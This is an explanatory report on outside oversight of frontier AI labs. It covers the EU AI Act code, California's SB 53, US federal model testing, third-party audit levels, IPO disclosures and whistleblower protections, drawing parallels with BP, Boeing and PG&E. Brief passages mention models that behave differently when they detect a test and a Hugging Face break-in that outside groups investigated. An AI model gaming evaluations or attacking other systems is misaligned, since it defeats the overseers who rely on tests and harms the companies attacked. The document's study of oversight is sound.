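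The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is a small team, but there are only a handful of leading labs. By comparison, OSHA made only one planned process safety inspection of Texas City in the years before the explosion. Secrecy is a bigger problem for outsiders. The code requires labs to publish only summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and labs can remove sensitive commercial information.

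Americans can see even less of what their federal government does. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The framework may be less than fully voluntary, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), because that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July. In November, the administration would not disclose details of the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). If testers find a dangerous flaw, people outside the government and the lab may not hear about it.

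Members of Congress have made three major proposals, none of which was law in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

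SB 53 does require a large developer to publish its safety framework, follow it, and publish a justification within 30 days of any important change. Outsiders can therefore compare those changes with rivals' releases without relying on the lab to disclose them voluntarily. California can also fine a lab for breaking its own framework. No comparable law made Amoco follow its own standards, which called for replacing blowdown stacks like the one at Texas City. However, each AI lab writes its own framework, so it has a reason to promise little.

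### An investigator the company does not choose

After a crash or an explosion, the NTSB or the Chemical Safety Board can demand records and publish what it finds. The public learned of the Telos survey at Texas City this way. AI has no such body. METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face break-in, but Carson, who runs the pro-regulation advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that they did so at OpenAI's discretion and within limits it set. He wants labs to be required to preserve their models' logs after an incident. He also treats incident reporting as wholly voluntary, overlooking the reporting that SB 53 requires.

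An investigator's report on one accident can warn of the next, as the British regulator's report on Grangemouth did for BP. METR's report could do the same for OpenAI, but a lab could decline to give outside investigators access after the next incident.

### Models that outsiders can test and models they can't

In one way, AI is easier to check than an airliner. Anyone with an account can test a released model thousands of times and publish the results, whereas the public could not feed a 737 MAX false sensor data to see how it responded. A lab that exaggerated what its product could do, as Theranos did, would have trouble hiding it for long.

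Testing for dangerous behavior is harder, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The EU's code lists this as a form of deception. A company may also never release its most capable models. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to others. For a model used only inside the lab, the developer's main duty is to send the state a summary of any assessment of "catastrophic risk resulting from internal use."

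These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, and they are confidential. An outsider who wants to know whether the lab's strongest model is safe has to trust either the lab or someone the lab has given access.

### Outside auditors

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits of AI labs from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The enacted law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. New York also dropped an audit requirement from its RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

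The EU's code goes further by requiring signatories to have independent evaluators test each new frontier model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe. Kodama and Chen report that the code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. That would be a large improvement on the few days that OpenAI's testers reportedly got in 2025. Evaluators may also need the model's written reasoning and a version with few safeguards.

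*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed that auditors examine whole companies as well as their models. It described four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which requires auditors to take less on trust than the one before.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system | The best of current practice |
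| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading labs |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, with access across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level of the audit, auditors might examine a model's internals, interview staff, or check how the company divides its computing power. That last check could have shown whether OpenAI's safety team got the computing power the company had promised it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep monitoring, since a finding can go out of date within days. They propose publishing redacted reports and giving the full ones to boards and, in some cases, regulators.

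The record of financial audits is a reason to expect only modest results from audits of AI labs. Auditors have extensive legal access to a listed company's books, yet they exposed only 10 percent of the corporate frauds that Dyck, Morse and Zingales counted. That figure leaves out frauds that auditors deterred. Still, auditors who depend on a company for their fees have a reason not to upset it. Brundage and colleagues recognize this, and propose creating a body to police the auditors and looking for other ways to pay them.

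In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, according to Carson. Evaluators could see much more than they do now if the companies keep this promise, but either company could withdraw it.

### What a stock-market listing adds

Because Anthropic is a listed company, it publishes regular accounts and is liable if it misleads investors. OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is also listed, but it is so large that its accounts reveal as little about one lab as BP's did about one refinery.

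A listed company has to disclose what matters to investors, which may not include a serious danger to other people. The Texas City explosion cost over $1.5 billion, about 5 percent of the cash BP's operations had brought in the year before. A near miss that cost nothing could matter even less to shareholders.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, similarly complains that those words, about 30 percent of the filing, describe harms as possible costs to Anthropic. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he had assembled with Oxfam. The filing mentioned overreliance on AI once and did not mention the loss of workers' skills. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document on risks to the public that also covers who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and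 authority to overrule it.

Some of the harms in his register came from other organizations' systems, such as a fraud-detection algorithm in the Netherlands, so Anthropic could not reasonably report them as its own. His broader point holds, because a prospectus does not have to add up the losses of people who own no shares. For the same reason, investors would learn more from a PG&E prospectus about the company's liability for fires than about which towers needed repair.

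PG&E's rate cases showed what maintenance its customers were paying for. AI labs set their own prices, so consumer groups have no public hearing where they could ask how much of customers' payments goes to safety research.

### Protection for employees

SB 53 bars labs from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. It protects only staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." An engineer on another team who notices a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law. Kodama and Chen note that such violations can now include a lab's false statements about catastrophic risk.

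Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. This gives employees part of what the 2024 open letter called for. At Boeing, Ed Pierson wrote to the whole board and got no reply.

Signatories of the EU's code promise not to retaliate against people who report serious risks to the authorities. Since August 2026, European whistleblower law has also protected lab employees whose contracts it covers. New York's final law omits whistleblower protections, according to MultiState.

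Neither SB 53 nor the code's promise specifically protects someone who goes to a newspaper. This gap matters less if officials act on complaints, as the federal laboratory regulator did when Erika Cheung wrote about Theranos. But that regulator could send inspectors, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a lab.

Unions can speak publicly without exposing any individual employee. Boeing's engineers went on strike over how managers treated them, and pilots' unions questioned the company about MCAS. SB 53 mentions labor organizations only to give them three seats on a body planning a public computing cluster. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 Google DeepMind employees in London were seeking to unionize, partly over military contracts. Lab employees can have great power without a union, as OpenAI's staff showed when they got Sam Altman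 reinstated, but that campaign was not meant to disclose a danger.

### How much stayed secret in regulated companies

Boeing, BP and PG&E were heavily regulated, but outsiders still missed most of the important information. Regulators had an estimate of future MAX crashes and BP's plan for the cement plug at Macondo, but published neither in time. PG&E filed thousands of pages without mentioning the worn hook because its inspectors had not found it. Compulsory reports can contain only what a company knows, and they do not by themselves inform the public if the regulator keeps them confidential.

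Under SB 53, information mostly goes from labs to a regulator and is not made public. California's legislature chose this because a detailed report might help someone repeat an attack. The state could publish reports later, or with the dangerous parts removed. NASA similarly removes pilots' names from their safety reports before publishing them.

Regulation still produced some of the best warnings in these cases, including the FAA's notice to airlines after the Lion Air crash. SB 53 lets officials pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The law does not require anyone to warn another lab whose models might do the same thing, or a company like Hugging Face that the models might attack.
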